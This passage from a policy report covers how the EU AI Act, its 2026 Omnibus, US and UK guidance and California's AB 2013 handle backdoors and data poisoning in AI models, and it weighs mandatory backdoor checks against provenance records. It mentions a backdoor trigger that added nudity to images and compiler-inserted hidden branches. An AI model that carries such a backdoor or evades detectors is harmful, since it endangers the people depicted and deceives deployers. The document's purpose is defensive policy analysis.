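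From December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a provider whose generator is not meant to produce such material if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. This test is hard to apply to a secret backdoor, such as the one Briglia and colleagues used to add nudity to pictures. Anyone who knew the trigger could reproduce the effect, but a provider that had not found the backdoor could argue that the effect was not foreseeable. Once someone reported misuse, the provider would need adequate measures to correct it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the generator for the prohibited purpose, and the law's recitals exclude accidental generation.

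### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus and Legal 500 give these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and training summaries for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of those models |
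| 2 December 2026 | The ban on generators of non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems can stay exempt from the high-risk requirements for a long time. If a company sells the first unit of a face-identification system to a private shopping centre in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A deployer that buys a camera system in 2028 should ask when that model first went on sale.

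### Voluntary guidance and US state law

Official guidance gives more practical advice on supply chains than the Act does. The US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues recommends that publishers of web-scale datasets provide cryptographic hashes and that users check their downloads against them. In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to track the provenance of their data, use hashes to verify it in storage and transit, and use digital signatures to authenticate revisions.

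The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, gives deployers more guidance. Under the code, an organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model should record why it chose that model, assess the risk and add controls to compensate. The organisation should also repeat evaluations on released models before using them. ETSI, a European standards body, built its own AI security baseline on the code.

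California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. The summary could help a deployer choose between suppliers, but the law does not require anyone to check the data for poisoning.

### Should the law require checks for backdoors?

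Neither Article 15 nor the articles on data, suppliers and deployers mention computational graphs or require anyone to inspect them. The closest requirement is in Annex IV of the Act, under which a provider's technical documentation must describe how the software components feed into each other and how the provider used pre-trained systems from third parties. This description should show that an enhancer runs before the detector, but it could be accurate and still omit a branch that a compromised compiler had added.

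Outside scrutiny is also limited, since independent bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III, according to the Omnibus. The same law lets a provider meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 by satisfying those of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. This may protect a deployer from backdoors, depending on whether the assessment examines training data and weights as well as ordinary software.

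One reason to make backdoor checks mandatory is that buyers can't easily do them. A buyer who tests a model on ordinary pictures will probably not notice a backdoor, and usually can't see the training data. The supplier can see the data, but has little commercial reason to pay for a check that customers can't verify. Another reason is that the people a failed camera puts at risk did not choose the model. Finally, a check by the supplier of a shared text encoder would protect every service that uses it, and would cost less than having each deployer repeat the work.

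The case against requiring a test by law is that it would need a pass mark, and no available test justifies one. Human reviewers miss most architectural backdoors, and research groups report very different accuracy for the same detectors on image generators. Even a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would delay about 50 of every 1,000 clean models. If the test were fixed and public, attackers would also know exactly what to evade, and people might trust a model that passed more than they should.

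Legal scholarship gives some support to the second view. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares the Act's provisions with machine-learning research and identifies shortcomings in them and likely difficulties in implementing them. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, because lawmakers had no settled benchmarks to cite.

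These objections are strong against a rule that every model must pass a backdoor detector, but much weaker against a rule that suppliers must keep provenance records, list their components and publish hashes. An auditor can check whether a record exists or a hash matches without knowing the trigger or relying on a research benchmark. Such rules would give a provider somewhere to start when it suspects a component, though they would not prove that a model has no backdoor.

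The hardest choice is whether to extend the duty to share information to everyone who publishes a free component, such as an enhancer. Doing so would close a gap that an attacker could use, but it would burden volunteers and researchers, some of whom might stop publishing, and a malicious publisher could supply false records. Keeping the duty on the company that builds the component into a high-risk system avoids that burden, but the company may be unable to find out how the component was trained.
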